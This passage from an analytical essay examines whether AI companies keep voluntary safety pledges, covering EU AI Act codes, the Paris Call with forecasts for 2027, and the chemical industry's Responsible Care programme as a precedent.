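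The prediction about legal deadlines was only partly right. As EU and American rules approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks, as predicted, but the promises to pause became weaker over the same period. The approaching rules seem to have led companies to produce more documentation without making them more willing to pause.

The EU has started to examine the clauses that let a company be less careful if its rivals are. According to Uuk, the EU's AI Office told companies in July 2026 that they could invoke such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and procedural safeguards. Companies can still use the clauses, but they will have to justify the decision to a regulator. Under the Seoul promise alone, they would have had to justify it only to the public.

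### One law and two codes

The AI Act has two voluntary codes, and Meta treated them differently. The earlier code, for general-purpose models, covers transparency, copyright and safety. About 26 companies signed it at the start, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Meta refused, arguing that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

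Meta refused to sign the general-purpose code, but a year later it signed the transparency code for AI-generated content. Both codes help companies show that they comply with the same law, and a company that refuses to sign either one still has to obey that law or risk a fine, so the legal duty can't explain why Meta signed only one. The amount of new work each code required can explain it. Meta already had a watermark and a preview of a checking tool, so it had begun much of the work the transparency code asked for. The general-purpose code covers how a company trains its models and manages their risks.

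Meta may instead have changed its view of European regulation, or decided that refusing the first code had brought it too much trouble. Two decisions by one company aren't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

A signature is also a poor guide to what a company does. Mistral signed the general-purpose code, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging it to publish a full safety framework. Signatories have to give the AI Office a framework, so Mistral may have written one that the public can't see. If so, the law would have led Mistral to write a framework when the Seoul promise did not, but only the AI Office could check it.

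### The Paris Call

The results of the newest joint pledge, the Paris Call, are not yet in, so they can still be forecast. Governments and AI companies signed it on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. Neither count includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

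The text includes some specific promises, but it sets no deadlines and names no one to check the companies' work. Stanciuc also notes that it has no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks teeth. If labelling is a good guide, the position after a year should look roughly like this:

| Promise | Relevant features | Forecast for November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Cheap and visible; one company can do it | Mostly kept, with more detail on capabilities than on risks |
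| Build mechanisms to shut models down, including during training | Concrete and under one company's control, but hidden | Companies describe them; outsiders can rarely test them |
| Support independent evaluation "where appropriate" | May delay a release; the wording leaves wide discretion | Uneven, with the companies that already do it doing most |
| Publish evaluation findings in a standard format and a shared public repository | Visible, but needs joint work | Late or incomplete |

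The repository is the best test of whether coordination and legal deadlines matter as much as the labelling record suggests. If most signatories are contributing to a common repository by November 2027 without a legal requirement, they matter less. The incident-sharing promise is too weak to test in the same way, because the signatories agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism would help.

The companies also promised to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This promise mostly repeats a legal duty in the EU, and it is unclear what a company would have to do differently in a country with no such standards.

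### A precedent from the chemical industry

Other industries have made similar promises, and there is much better data on the chemical industry's. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public trust in American chemical companies kept falling through the decade. In 1989 their main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

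The codes specified what companies had to organise but set no required level of performance. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how large the reduction should be. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to verify the grades. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

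King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the emissions that American factories had to report to the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The method had three main steps:

1. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
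2. They estimated how much a factory of a given size in a given part of the industry would normally emit that year, and subtracted this from what it did emit.
3. They averaged the results for each company and compared how fast members and non-members improved.

In symbols, a factory's score in a given year was

E − (α + β₁s + β₂s²)

where E is its toxicity-weighted emissions, s is its size, and the other values come from all the factories in its sector that year. A positive score meant that the factory was dirtier than its peers.

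Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about concluding that membership made things worse, but more confident that it had not helped.

The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, which the association could easily have presented as a success. Only the comparison with non-members showed that the programme probably didn't cause the fall. TikTok's count of three billion labelled posts similarly doesn't show whether its pledge caused the labelling.

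King and Lenox suggested that membership could hide careless companies by making them look like careful ones. They contrasted the programme with a more successful one in the nuclear power industry, where a government regulator could act on the industry body's findings and in one case ordered a shutdown. They proposed that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders" who can judge a company's performance and act on it.

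The safety frameworks resemble Responsible Care in worrying ways, because companies write their own thresholds and mostly judge their own compliance. Some companies do better. G42 promises an annual outside audit, and Anthropic promises a roughly annual review, though Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic's review covers procedures and not results. The record on marking AI-generated images is more encouraging. In the 2025 survey of image generators, companies that had signed the White House commitments marked their images more often than other companies did, so there is no sign that poor performers signed to deflect criticism.

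By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced Responsible Care's codes with a new management system and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later argued in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on outside pressure and impartial checks, and cited a government report that credited the research with helping to improve the programme. A weak programme can therefore get better, but improving this one took more than a decade and a public measurement of its failure.

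### Why labelling may be a poor guide

Labelling is a single case, and anyone who picks five features after seeing how it turned out will find some that fit. The features also tend to occur together. A watermark is concrete, cheap and under one company's control, so we can't tell from its success which of these mattered. On the White House scores, cost was a reasonably good predictor and control was a bad one, while the results for bug bounties contradicted what nearly all the features predicted.

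Labelling failures are also unusually easy to see. A reporter can post 200 pictures and count the labels, and each missing label does little harm by itself. The disasters that safety frameworks are supposed to prevent are rare, so a company could ignore its framework for years without anything visible going wrong. King and Lenox had the same problem with chemical accidents, which were too rare to be a measure of a company's performance, so they used routine emissions instead. The risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon has no obvious substitute measure of this kind.

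The biggest difference between the labelling pledges and the Seoul commitments is how much a company must give up to keep them. No company had to delay a model for long to add a watermark, but keeping the central promise at Seoul might require a company to abandon a model. The labelling record is therefore weak evidence of how a company would behave with billions of dollars at stake, and it probably makes companies look more likely to keep such a promise than they are.

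The promises to pause became weaker as models became more capable, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies hold more firmly to their promises when the stakes are high. Executives may still care far more about preventing a catastrophe than about labelling AI-generated content, and so take the promise to pause more seriously even though it is more expensive to keep. Work that companies keep private would be consistent with this.

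### What voluntary pledges gave lawmakers

None of this makes voluntary pledges useless. Voluntary work on marks gave the drafters of the EU's transparency code working methods to copy.

Safety frameworks followed a similar path to AI labeling. Companies began publishing them in September 2023, the Seoul signatories promised more in 2024, and the EU and California then wrote them into their rules. If a company calls one of the best provisions impractical, regulators can also point to a competitor that has already adopted it.

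Outsiders can also hold companies to the text of a pledge, but vague wording sometimes made that hard for Wang and colleagues. They recommend that future pledges name a specific goal, say what evidence would show that a company had met it, and fit the duties to each company's business. A 2024 White House pledge on sexual abuse imagery did some of this, for example by giving Meta and Microsoft different duties.

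What lawmakers can take from a pledge depends on how specific the voluntary work was. The EU could take particular kinds of marks from labelling, which a regulator can look for in a file, while California took mainly a type of document from the frameworks. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A company that writes a precise framework takes on more legal risk than one that writes "as appropriate", so the law could encourage vaguer promises unless regulators also set minimum contents.
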